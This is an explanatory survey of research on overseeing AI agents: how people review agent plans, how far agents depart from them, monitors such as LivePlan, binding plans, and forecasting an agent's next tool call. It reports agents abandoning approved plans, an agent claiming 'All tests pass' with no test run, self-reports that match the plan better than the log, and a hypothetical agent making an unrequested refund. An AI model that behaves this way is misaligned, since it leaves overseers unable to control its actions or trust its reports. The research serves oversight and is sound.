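Even careful readers can miss an assumption that isn't in the plan. One practitioner received a plan that relied on a connection between two systems. A network restriction made the connection impossible, but the restriction was recorded only deep in another team's wiki. Another practitioner pointed out that some constraints are never written down. Waypoint's list of unreachable sources may help in the first case, since a reader who knows about the wiki can see that the agent never opened it. If only one colleague knows about a constraint, that colleague has to see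 the plan.

The largest of these studies suggests that people also have trouble judging the plans they do read. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, exchanging currency and planning a trip. Some participants could edit the plan before the run, and others could not. Within each of these groups, some could check and correct every action during the run, while others had to accept whatever the agent did. This produced four groups of about 60 people.

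Three of the six original plans were flawed, but people trusted them about as much as the good ones. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan to lead to a correct result, depending on the task and the group, compared with 81% to 97% for the good plans. Being able to edit the plans didn't improve people's judgement. He et al. think the plans' clear, logical structure made them look trustworthy.

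Editing helped with one flawed plan and harmed several others. In the currency task, the plan put two trades into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. Nobody who had to use the original plan got a correct result, while 10% to 13% of people who could edit it did. In the alarm task, the original plan was already correct. Editing made it worse on average, and correct results fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. People who could edit plans also reported more mental demand and frustration.

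Checking actions during the run helped with a problem that people could not have caught by reviewing the plan. In the trip task, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people with the original plan, those who could correct the agent's actions got the right result 23% of the time, compared with 6% for those who couldn't.

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so these success rates are out of date. Requiring one action per step also created a kind of flaw that most plan modes wouldn't have. The finding about trust may hold up better, because newer models write plans that are at least as fluent. But their plans are probably wrong less often, so a user who trusts every plan will make fewer mistakes than the participants did.

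### What a more structured plan changed

Felder and colleagues designed Waypoint on the assumption that people will read selectively. To test it, they had 16 developers plan two new features for an open-source bookmark manager none of them knew: a trash folder for deleted bookmarks and manual ordering of lists. Each developer planned one feature with Waypoint and the other with the native plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, and the researchers varied the order of the tasks and tools.

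Once the first plan was ready, reviewing and revising it took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the native plan modes. Developers asked for 21 rounds of revision in each condition, so the extra time went into longer rounds, including the agent's own work on revisions. They also made more requests and comments:

| What the request or comment concerned | Waypoint | Native plan modes |
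|---|---|---|
| Tests, acceptance criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| What the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| How to implement it | 6 | 7 |
| Clarification or more detail | 25 | 14 |
| How the plan was presented | 7 | 12 |
| Steering the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Approval of part of the plan | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 54 |

The first two rows made up 42% of the total with Waypoint and 24% with the native modes. With Waypoint, developers spent less of their effort making the plan readable and more on what the software should do and how to verify it. Some of this shift probably comes from the format, because a visible checklist of criteria prompts people to add to it. Even with Waypoint, not every developer was an active reviewer. Across both conditions, developers made no requests or comments in 7 of the 32 sessions.

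It is less clear whether developers understood the Waypoint plans better. Fifteen of the 16 thought they did, and developers were more willing to let the agent carry out those plans (3.88 compared with 3.38 on a five-point scale). But their scores on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan didn't differ significantly. Such a short quiz could easily have missed a real improvement, but a well-organised plan could also have made developers more confident without improving their understanding.

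Agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans without human help. Every implementation passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, but so did 16 implementations that had no plan. The tests therefore couldn't show whether planning had helped, and they also missed serious gaps. In one native run, the agent passed even though it stopped after the server-side work and left out the planned changes to the website and mobile app.

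The researchers therefore traced 51 commitments that developers had added to the plans. One developer, for example, asked for the trash folder to keep items for 30 days and show the days remaining. Agents carried out 31 of 33 commitments from the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 from the native ones. Six of the seven missed commitments from the native plans concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. Waypoint tells the implementing agent to run its checks and record the evidence, so these instructions may explain the difference better than the quality of the review does.

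Implementation took 21.7 minutes and cost $4.15 on average with Waypoint, compared with 15.0 minutes and $3.29 with the native modes. Including review, the total time was about 40 minutes with Waypoint and 23 without. The developers seemed to think the extra time was worthwhile for some work. Fourteen of 16 said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes, while one would switch to the faster native mode for a small bug fix.

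### Bringing out unstated requirements

Defenders of plan modes can reply that planning is useful even if people review the plan badly, because it reveals requirements that users hadn't stated. The spreadsheet study by Kumar and colleagues is a good test of this. Each of its 24 participants did one task in plan mode and a similar one with an agent that started work immediately. Half created a household budget and a personal schedule, and the other half chose a holiday and a film from large tables of data.

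Clarifying questions drew out requirements early. Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and these answers accounted for 37% of the new requirements they expressed in plan mode. Only 10% of new requirements came up after the agent had edited the workbook, compared with 35% without plan mode. The answers also added detail to requirements that participants had already mentioned. Reading the plan accounted for only 7% of new requirements, and 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan.

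With requirements settled earlier, people spent fewer turns refining the workbook afterwards (1.4 on average, compared with 2.2). Tasks took longer overall, at 10.4 minutes with plan mode and 8.8 minutes without it. The agent used about a third fewer tokens (the units of text a model generates) with plan mode, which makes a run cheaper.

With or without plan mode, the final workbooks had similar contents and almost everyone was satisfied with them. Planning brought requirements out sooner, but people expressed about the same number of distinct requirements either way, 6.5 per task in plan mode and 6.4 without it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the agent may have asked about things that users would have mentioned later anyway, or that it would have included without being told.

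Most participants still preferred plan mode, especially for creating something from scratch. The exceptions were mainly people who gave detailed instructions at the start or who liked to see a result and adjust it. One of them felt that if plan mode required that much planning, they might as well do it themselves.

Learning a requirement early helps more when the agent would otherwise have done something hard to undo. With a spreadsheet, a late requirement means another round of edits. But if the shop's supervisor specifies "only refund the order in the complaint" after the agent has refunded both, the shop has to ask a customer to return the extra refund. All the tasks in the spreadsheet study were easy to correct, so the study probably understates the value of early questions for agents that take irreversible actions.

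## Checking whether the agent follows the plan it showed

A plan helps an overseer anticipate an agent's actions only if the agent keeps to it. Overseers can check this by comparing the plan with the log of the agent's actions, during or after the run. This takes some care because agents can change course for good reasons as well as bad ones.

### Measuring plan divergence

Plan divergence is the share of a plan that the agent did not carry out in the planned order. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, define it as

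Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Here P is the list of planned steps, |P| is its length, and L is the log. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that appears in both P and L in the same order, even if other steps come between them. Divergence is 0 when the log contains every planned step in order, and 1 when it contains none of them.

Suppose the shop's agent plans five steps: read the policy, list the orders, issue the refund, e-mail the customer, and finish. Its log contains four: list the orders, e-mail the customer, issue the refund, and finish. The longest common subsequence has three steps (orders, refund, finish), so divergence is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Half of that comes from the agent never reading the policy, and half from it promising the customer a refund by e-mail before issuing it.

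A low divergence score means that the agent did what it planned, but it may have done other things too, because extra steps don't raise the score. In the original refund run, the agent carried out all five of these steps in order and also refunded order 1017. Its divergence is 0, even though the extra refund was the mistake.

### How far coding agents depart from their plans

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. They sorted 355,942 tool calls into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then used a language model to extract the planned steps from what the agents had written, and sorted those steps into the same types. In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, the mean divergence between the two was 0.357. Agents abandoned 27.7% of their stated steps on average,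 so most of the divergence seems to come from dropped steps rather than reordered ones.

These figures are rough. With only six types, an agent that planned to edit one file but edited another still counts as following its plan. The median session also had 59 actions and only six planned steps, so each step had many chances to be matched. Both make divergence look smaller than it was. But in a hand-checked sample, 33 of 171 extracted steps weren't in the agent's text, and invented steps can make divergence look larger.

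These plans included task lists and passing remarks about what the agent would do next, made at any point before the last tool call. Users hadn't reviewed most of them, and agents may follow a plan more closely when a user has accepted it.

Developers were no more likely to later change or remove the agent's code when divergence was high (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35), though a modest effect in either direction is still possible. Later edits are an imperfect sign of a mistake, since developers also change code that works. Still, using total divergence to choose which runs to inspect would probably work little better than choosing at random.

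### Why self-reports hide departures

An agent's closing self-report is a poor way to find departures from the plan. In the same sessions, self-reports mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. Some omissions are unavoidable, because a report that listed every action would be as long as the log. But the reports also gave little idea of the overall work. A model reconstructing the types of action from the report alone scored about 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

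Some reports also matched the plan better than they matched the log. Suppose that after sending the e-mail too early, the shop's agent writes, "I refunded the order and e-mailed the customer." The plan has both steps in that order, so it matches 100% of the report. The log has them in the reverse order, so it matches only 50% of the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call the difference, here 0.5, the repair index. Its median across 2,327 sessions was zero, but it tended to be higher in sessions that diverged more from the plan (a rank correlation of 0.55) and was mostly positive in those that diverged most.

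Part of that rise follows from how the index is calculated. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so it must match any report at least as well as the plan does, and the index can't be positive. The positive scores at high divergence are better evidence, because a report doesn't have to resemble an abandoned plan. But they concern only the order of events, and don't show that the agents meant to mislead anyone or that the reports were wrong about the results.

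The researchers also tried to measure how many claims in the reports were unsupported by having a model check claims against the log. They then checked 99 of these claims by hand. The model judged 67% of the 99 supported, while the researchers judged only 36% supported, and the two agreed little more often than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.185), so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. One claim they judged unsupported was "All tests pass", from a session whose log showed no test run. Anyone who plans to have a second model compare reports with logs should first test whether it is this lenient.

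### When following the plan helps

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of plan-following. It covers 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a research system for fixing software bugs. The runs used four models that are now well behind the best. SWE-agent's standard instructions include a plan with four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. The study therefore tests how well agents follow a plan that someone gave them, which may differ from how well they follow their own.

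Liu and colleagues score compliance in three ways. For the run with the early e-mail, the scores would be:

| Measure | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Phase compliance | Share of planned phases that occur at all | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Order compliance | Share of planned phases that first occur in the planned order | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Phase fidelity | Number of planned phases, divided by the number of different phases planned or performed | 5/5 = 1 |

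Overall compliance is the cube root of the product of the three measures, here (0.8 × 0.6 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.78. Phase fidelity penalizes some unplanned work. If the agent had also closed the customer's account, it would have fallen from 1 to 5/6. But a second refund is the same kind of action as the first, so the run with the mistaken refund would get a perfect score on all three measures.

The researchers ran the agents under eight settings: the standard plan, no plan, two plans with a phase removed, two with phases added, one with the phases reordered, and the standard plan repeated every five steps. Every model's success rate fell when the plan was removed and rose when it was repeated, although repetition clearly improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues think that a plan has less influence on the agent as file contents and error messages pile up after it. Reminders add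 only a little text, but they would reinforce a bad plan as well as a good one.

Overall, the models performed worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. Without a plan, they used the approach they had learned in training, which often included that phase. When the plan left out validation, GPT-5 mini tended to submit incorrect patches that it would otherwise have caught and fixed. The result is less clear for DeepSeek-R1. It wrote malformed tool calls on 349 bugs when the plan left out reproduction, so its failures are weak evidence about the plan's quality. Users who edit plans should still be careful about deleting a checking step to save time.

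Higher compliance was associated with success for two of the four models. GPT-5 mini showed the opposite trend, though not significantly, because it skipped the reproduction phase on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Each model also fixed between 4 and 16 bugs only when it had no plan, after the researchers allowed for random variation. On those bugs, the plan had told the model to write a test first, but the test was wrong and the model kept changing its patch to try to pass it. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should use compliance as a signal and not try to maximise it.

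Agents don't reliably follow plans they write themselves. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans for household simulations, web tasks and programming, and checked whether each run contained every planned step in order. When the agent simply had the plan in its instructions, 12% to 45% of runs passed this check on three of the four benchmarks, and 42% to 68% passed on the other.

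Agents kept to longer plans less often. On one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 39% of its plans with four or five steps, but only 6% of those with more than ten. An all-or-nothing test gets harder with every added step, so this doesn't mean that the agent was less likely to follow any particular step. The test is also imprecise. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.35), and the automatic check agreed with them about as weakly. An overseer would do better to rely more on a plan's next few steps than on its last ones.

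### Should a good agent follow its plan?

A good agent learns new things during a run, after writing its plan, and should use them. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman makes the classic argument against treating plans as instructions. She contrasts two ways of sailing. A European navigator charts a course and works to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, starts with a destination and responds to the wind, waves and stars along the way. He can point to his destination at any moment but can't describe his course.

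Suchman argues that all purposeful action is closer to the Trukese kind. People leave their plans vague because they can't foresee the circumstances, and afterwards they describe what they did as though it had followed the plan. She compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the detail because the traveller can also look at the terrain. She was writing about people, and criticising machines whose designers assumed that people act by carrying out plans. Vera and Simon defended the view she criticised, that intelligence consists of processing symbols. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise that side of the debate as holding that plans do control action and departures from them are exceptions.

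The evidence from agents is closer to Suchman's view. In the developers' sessions, agents routinely departed from their plans, and the departures had no clear link to later corrections. The drift in agents' self-reports also resembles her account of how people describe their actions afterwards. In the household simulations of Oota and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 63% of the time when it could revise the plan after each step and 56% when it had to follow the original. But improvising isn't always better, and on programming tasks two of the three models did better with the fixed plan.

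However, Suchman's argument concerns how to act well, and an overseer also needs to know what the agent will do next and decide whether to allow it. An agent can revise its plan many times and the overseer can still anticipate its actions, provided that it shows each revision before acting on it. Users seem to mind when it doesn't. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, classified 6,623 failures that people had described on Reddit. The agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved, in 11.5% of them, and failed to adapt when circumstances changed in only 0.5%. These shares don't show how often either happens, because people tend to post about what annoys them, and an unannounced departure may annoy them more than a failure to adapt.

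An accepted plan also limits what the agent may do, and those limits shouldn't change just because the agent has found a better way to do the task. Skipping the refund policy lookup is harmless if the shop's agent already has the policy in its instructions, but refunding another order is not. When the agent's steps are hard to predict, it can still state its goal and limits, for example "refund order 1042 only, up to $60".

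### Catching drift during the run

*From Plan to Action*'s research team built LivePlan, a system that checks for departures before each action runs, and describes it in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026). LivePlan adds each pending action to a record of the run, then applies fixed rules to see whether the agent is drifting. It looks for ten kinds of drift in two groups:

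- **Blocking drifts** include patching before finding the bug, submitting without validation, and going round in circles. LivePlan rejects the pending action and gives the agent advice. After five rejections in a row, it lets the action run so that the agent doesn't get stuck.
- **Non-blocking drifts** include repeating an earlier action or spending more than seven steps in a row on one phase. LivePlan lets the action run and adds advice for the next step.

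The rules don't use a language model, so checking takes only milliseconds. The advice comes either from a set of standard messages or from a second, stronger model, which LivePlan consults at most once every five steps. Liu and colleagues compared this with using only the standard messages, and with asking the stronger model for advice every five steps whether or not the agent had drifted. These are the shares of bugs each agent fixed on SWE-bench Pro, a difficult set of real programming problems:

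| Agent's model | No help | Standard messages | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

Constant advice could also do harm. With it, the three agents failed on 16, 11 and 17 bugs that they had fixed without help, compared with 2, 2 and 7 with LivePlan, though random variation explains some of these failures. In one case, the adviser told the agent to keep looking for the faulty code after the agent had found it. With LivePlan, the average cost per bug rose from $0.05 to $0.15 for DeepSeek-V3 and from $0.78 to $1.04 for Gemini, and didn't change for MiniMax.

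The rules alone did much less than the full system. On bugs where the unaided agent gave the same result twice, the standard messages raised success by 0.5, 3.8 and 0 percentage points, while the full system raised it by 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4. Most of the benefit therefore depended on an adviser capable of correcting the drift. An alert to a person in that role will help only if they understand the task well enough to redirect the agent.

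A person would also get many false alarms. With MiniMax, LivePlan consulted its adviser in 83% of runs, but the agent could fix 52.5% of the bugs without help. So at least 35% of the runs must have triggered advice on a bug the agent could fix by itself. That is acceptable when the adviser is a model that costs a few cents per run, but a developer who got an alert on almost every run would soon stop reading the alerts.

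### Matching consequential actions to the plan

Overseers could get fewer alerts if the system compared only consequential actions with the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest displaying which planned steps have a matching action in the log, and which actions match no planned step. Alerting on every unplanned action would produce too many alerts. An average of 87% of the actions in their sessions had no counterpart in a plan, largely because the plans were so short. But only 1,148 of the tool calls, or 0.3%, matched their patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. Alerting only on unplanned calls of this kind would produce about one alert for every five sessions, even if none of them had been in a plan.

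For the shop, the rule could require every refund to match a planned refund by order number and amount, with each planned refund used only once. The $60 refund for order 1042 would go through. The $85 refund for order 1017 would have no match, so the harness would hold it and alert the supervisor. This rule catches the mistake that divergence and all three compliance scores miss, because it compares the details of the call as well as its type.

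The rule needs a precise plan. "Refund the customer for the late delivery" contains no order number to check, and a model that interprets the phrase loosely might accept both refunds. The rule also needs a good list of consequential actions. The patterns in the coding study cover a few dangerous commands, but they would not catch an e-mail to the wrong person.

### Asking again when the task changes

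Sometimes the agent discovers that it can't do what the supervisor approved. Suppose the customer's card has expired and the shop can offer only store credit. The agent could still close the ticket, but the customer would get something different from what the supervisor agreed to. The agent should show a revised plan and wait for approval. If the payment system is slow and the agent just has to try again, it doesn't need to ask, because nothing the supervisor agreed to has changed.

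A developer can specify in advance which departures from the plan require the agent to ask for approval again. These might include changing who receives something, spending more, using new data, skipping a promised check or taking an irreversible action that wasn't in the plan. There is little direct evidence on how well this works. In the Reddit reports, Mittal and colleagues found more failures in which agents took consequential actions without asking (4.2%) than in which they asked unnecessarily (1.2%). Each request stops the run until someone answers, and some Magentic-UI users complained that requests can become excessive. Limiting them to changes in the terms of the task would avoid many of these interruptions.

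### Plans that bind the agent

The strictest remedy is to make it impossible for the agent to depart from its plan. The agent writes the plan as a program that lists every permitted branch in advance, and other software runs the program exactly as written. The shop's plan might be to list the orders, then refund $60 and e-mail the customer if order 1042 arrived more than a week late, and otherwise ask the supervisor. No branch refunds order 1017, so the agent can't refund it, whatever it finds in the order list.

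Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, built such a system for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. They wanted to stop malicious text on a web page from giving the agent new instructions, but the design also lets an overseer see every course the run could take. One model writes the whole program before it sees the screen. During the run, a second model answers questions written into the program, such as whether the login page is open, and the answers determine which branch runs next.

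The planner has to anticipate many situations, so its plans for these tasks were long, averaging 213 lines, with 41 tool calls and 40 branches. About half of each plan was fallback steps that didn't run. Few users would read 213 lines carefully, given how often developers skim much shorter plans. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen and decide as they went. The program also leaves some details of its actions open. It may specify a click on the "confirm" button, but the second model has to find that button and could choose the wrong one.

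Binding plans are more practical for agents with a small set of well-defined tools. In an earlier test environment where agents called functions to do things like send e-mails and read calendars, plans averaged only about five tool calls and four branches. The shop's refund agent works similarly, so a supervisor could realistically read its whole plan. A developer could also bind only the refund and e-mail steps and leave lookups unrestricted.

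## Forecasting which tool call comes next

Most agents aren't bound to follow a plan, so an overseer who wants to know what they will do next needs a forecast. Software can make one by estimating the next tool call from the run so far.

Most recent research on forecasting an agent's next tool call aims to make agents faster. In a technique called speculation, a second model guesses the next call while the agent is still reasoning, and the system runs the guessed call early. If the agent then asks for the same call, the result is ready; otherwise, the system discards the guess. These experiments don't involve overseers, but they provide good measurements of how predictable an agent's calls are.

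### What a forecast contains

A full forecast gives a probability for each possible next call, including its arguments (values such as an order number and an amount), and for the calls after it. In 2024, Chung, Niekum and Krueger, in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separated two questions that a forecaster can answer:

- **Action prediction** estimates which actions the agent will take in the next L steps, or P(aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊L | run so far).
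- **Event prediction** estimates the probability that a particular kind of event happens at least once in those L steps.

Suppose the shop's agent has just received the order list. A forecaster might give a 90% chance that the next call is the $60 refund for order 1042, and only a 3% chance that it is a refund for order 1017. The same forecaster might give a 40% chance of a refund for order 1017 within the next three calls. The supervisor needs the 40% figure, because the 3% figure alone looks reassuring.

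### How to score it

The simplest score is top-choice accuracy, the share of calls for which the forecaster's top guess was right. Speculation researchers usually require the tool name and every argument to match, because the result of a slightly different call is useless to them. This is sometimes too strict for an overseer, who may not care how the agent words a web search, although for a refund the order number matters as much as the tool.

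A forecaster can also get partial credit. *Speculate While You Reason* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives no credit if the tool name is wrong, and otherwise averages how well each argument matches. A forecast of a $60 refund for order 1017 would score 0.5 if the agent refunded $85 for that order.

Accuracy ignores how confident a forecaster was. Suppose the agent makes an unrequested refund on 40% of tickets like this one. Forecaster A gives a 40% chance every time, and forecaster B gives 5%. Both consider the refund unlikely, so as yes-or-no predictions both are right 60% of the time. Two other scores show that A is better (lower is better for both):

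- The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A scores 0.24 and B scores 0.36.
- The log score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A scores 0.67 and B scores 1.23. This score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

Rare, consequential calls need a separate score. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of calls were irreversible, so a forecaster that never predicted an irreversible call would be right 99.2% of the time about whether the next call is irreversible, but would miss every irreversible call. Developers should report recall, the share of consequential calls that the forecaster predicted, along with the number of false alarms. None of the accuracy figures below gives recall for irreversible calls.

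### How errors add up

Forecasts of several calls in a row are much less reliable than forecasts of one. If errors are independent, a forecaster that is 90% accurate on each call has a 59% chance of getting five in a row right. At 75% accuracy, which is close to the best results below, the chance falls to 24%.

Errors aren't independent in practice. In *LEAP*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a small model guess up to three steps ahead on a set of planning tasks. Its first guess was right 71% of the time. When the earlier guesses were right and the run hadn't ended, its second guess was right 81% of the time and its third 80%. The later rates are probably higher because a correct first guess is a sign of a familiar task. Multiplying the three rates gives 46%, compared with 36% if every guess had a 71% chance of being right.

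Predicting further ahead is even harder. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports that every model's correctness fell steadily as the number of steps it had to predict rose from one to three. However, the benchmark tested whether the predicted steps suited the task, not whether a particular agent took them.

An event forecast can be right despite some of these errors. If the forecaster expects both refunds and then an e-mail, but the agent sends the e-mail between the refunds, the predicted sequence is wrong but the warning about order 1017 is still right.

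### Simulating the agent or reading its internal state

Chung and colleagues compared two ways of forecasting what reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn rewards, would do in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A predictor had to forecast an agent's actions over the next five steps, or whether the agent would step on a blue tile in that time.

In the simulation method, the researchers trained a world model of the game, let the agent play in it, and gave the simulated runs to the predictor. In the inner-state method, they gave the predictor the intermediate computations behind the agent's current action.

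The inner state helped most with agents that plan explicitly by trying out moves in their own world model, since the predictor could see those moves. It helped moderately with an agent that behaves as if it plans but has no separate planning procedure, and very little with one that doesn't plan. For these last two agents, simulation worked well when its world model was accurate, giving better results than the inner-state method did for the explicit planners. When the simulation's world model was less accurate, the inner-state method was generally more robust.

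Events were generally harder to predict than actions. Chung and colleagues suggest that an agent may ignore events unrelated to its goal, in which case its internal state would contain little information about them. This could be a problem for overseers too. If the shop's agent doesn't register that nobody asked for the second refund, a predictor won't find that fact in the agent's internal state.

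To simulate a tool-using agent, the world model has to predict what each tool will return. In *ObsSpec* (2026), a small model predicted the exact output in 66.4% of 47,762 attempts. It was right 80.0% of the time for a command that prints a file, but only 48.5% of the time for Python commands. Printed files were easier to predict partly because the agent had often created or read the file earlier. A wrong prediction gives the simulated agent information that the real one won't have, though this won't always change the agent's next call.

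Sometimes an overseer can use a copy of the real tools instead. The shop could copy its order database and let the agent handle the ticket there first. If the agent refunded order 1017 in the copy, the supervisor would find out before any money moved. But the agent might choose differently in the real run.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used language models' internal activations to predict whether a task needs a tool. They had six models try tasks without tools, and labelled a tool as necessary if the model failed. For each model, they then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input, on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others. The probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on AUROC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen task that needs a tool above one that doesn't (0.5 is chance). They did much better than the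 models' own stated reasoning.

These probes detect whether a model needs a tool, which differs from whether it will use one. One model made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could have solved without tools. A forecast based on need alone would have missed many of those calls. Probes also require access to the model's activations, which companies usually don't give to customers.

### Training a forecaster on past runs

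An overseer with enough logs can train a separate model to imitate the agent's choices. Xu and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They ran the agent on a set of tasks and recorded each call it made, with the task and the earlier calls and results.
2. They left out the agent's reasoning, so the forecaster would learn only which call came next.
3. They trained a small model on these records.
4. They tested it on tasks that weren't in the training set.

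With an agent based on Qwen3-32B, the trained forecaster correctly predicted 64% to 75% of the agent's decisions, depending on the benchmark. Before training, the same small model predicted 2% to 25%. Training took about 1,000 recorded examples and a few minutes per benchmark. On one benchmark, a quarter of the data gave 71.5% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for the full set. A business with a modest number of logged runs could therefore train a forecaster for its own agent.

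A forecaster's potential accuracy depends partly on the agent's consistency. When Xu and colleagues replayed the agent from the same points, it made the same choice about 97% of the time on two planning benchmarks, but only 65% of the time on a customer-support benchmark, where the original choices involved some randomness. On that benchmark, the small forecaster reached 64% accuracy, and two larger ones reached 68% and 70%. When an agent's choices vary this much, probabilities are more useful to an overseer than a single guess.

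The main weakness of these forecasters is that they are less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. On one benchmark, accuracy was 82% for tasks whose sequence of calls also appeared in the training data and 65% for the rest. Forecasters trained on one planning benchmark and tested on the other were only 23% to 30% accurate. A forecaster trained on an agent's past behavior is least reliable when the agent does something unusual, which is when overseers most need a warning.

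A new agent may have little history. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) trained predictors on games played by 13 agents, then tested them on 91 unfamiliar agents built by students. The agents bargained over how to split a sum of money or haggled over a price, and the main task was to predict whether an agent would accept an offer. In the bargaining games, the best AUROC rose from 0.67 with no past games by the agent being predicted to 0.83 with 16.

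Shapira and colleagues had a small language model read each game, ignored its answer, and fed its internal activations and facts about the game to a statistical model. With 16 past games, this beat a larger model's own predictions by about six percentage points in both kinds of game. The small model is separate from the agent, so the method works even if the overseer has no access to the agent's internals. But accepting or rejecting an offer is a much simpler choice than picking a tool and all its arguments.

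### Prompting a model to guess

The easiest method is to show a model the run so far and ask what the agent will do next. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) reported up to 55% accuracy with this kind of approach across several settings, but later studies found much lower accuracy when every argument in the tool call had to match.

In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini guess the actions of agents based on newer models, then gave it a memory of past runs. Part of this memory was a table of how often each kind of action followed another. If 150 of the shop's last 200 order lookups were immediately followed by a refund, the table would give a 75% chance of a refund after the next lookup. The table leaves out the details of the ticket, so the memory also included similar past runs and examples of wrong guesses.

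Ji and colleagues compared how well small outside models and the agent's own model predict the agent's next tool call. They prompted the agent's model to guess without reasoning first, and they also trained the agent to make such guesses. The results below come from different agents and tasks, so small differences between them mean little.

| Who makes the guess | Exact matches | Source |
|---|---|---|
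| A different model | 12.5–20.5% | Li and colleagues |
| A different model with a memory of past runs | 17–28% | Li and colleagues |
| A smaller model from the same family | 9–22% | Ji and colleagues |
| The agent's own model | 29–33% | Ji and colleagues |
| The agent's own model, trained to guess | 61–66% | Ji and colleagues |
| A small model trained on the agent's past calls | 64–75% | Xu and colleagues |

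Familiarity with the particular agent seems to matter more than general ability. The guessing models were fairly weak, though, and current leading models might do better. On three of the four benchmarks behind the first two rows, Li and colleagues counted only calls that read information, so those results are little help in predicting calls that issue refunds or send e-mails.

### What visible reasoning adds

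Many agents write out their reasoning before they call a tool, which gives a forecaster that can read it more information. To measure how much this helps, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *SPORK*, copied an agent's text just after it began to reason and forced an immediate tool call from the copy. Across five benchmarks, the forced call named the right tool 75% to 99.6% of the time, but its arguments were exactly right only 8% to 84% of the time.

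On a set of questions that required web searches, the copy predicted the arguments correctly 7.6% of the time at the start of the reasoning, 61.0% with 80% of the reasoning, and 97.5% at the end. The most accurate forecasts therefore come just before the call, when a person has almost no time to use them. For the shop, an early forecast might show that a refund is coming but not which order it is for.

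The copy's confidence can help an overseer decide which forecasts to trust. On the search questions, the copy gave its predicted tool name an average probability of 0.90 when the prediction was right and 0.46 when it was wrong. On customer-service tasks without reasoning, the average was about 0.98 in both cases, so confidence did not help tell right forecasts from wrong ones.

Reasoning text may also contain information that ordinary reading misses. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained forecasters on the reasoning of two small models. One task was to predict how often a model would repeat its answer if rerun. For one model, the forecaster's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the results, compared with 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text. For the other, removing the reasoning from the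 forecaster's input reduced the correlation from 0.57 to 0.32.

Levy and colleagues also predicted which parts of a prompt had affected an answer, but they didn't forecast tool calls. Their forecasters often did poorly on a new dataset without some further training on it. Still, an overseer could use a similar forecaster to estimate how likely an agent is to change its decision.

This source of information may be shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

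### Why past behaviour may not settle the next action

Forecasts based on past behaviour also have a theoretical limit. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied an idealised agent that always takes the action it expects to have the best result. An observer sees the agent's past decisions and their results, but not its beliefs about how the world works. The agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the situations the observer has seen. In a new situation, the agent is:

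- **weakly predictable** if the observer can rule out at least one action
- **strongly predictable** if the observer can rule out every action except one.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system chooses between two treatments whose success depends on the patient's blood pressure. In the data, 40% of patients had good blood pressure. For those patients, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. The system will now treat patients who take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

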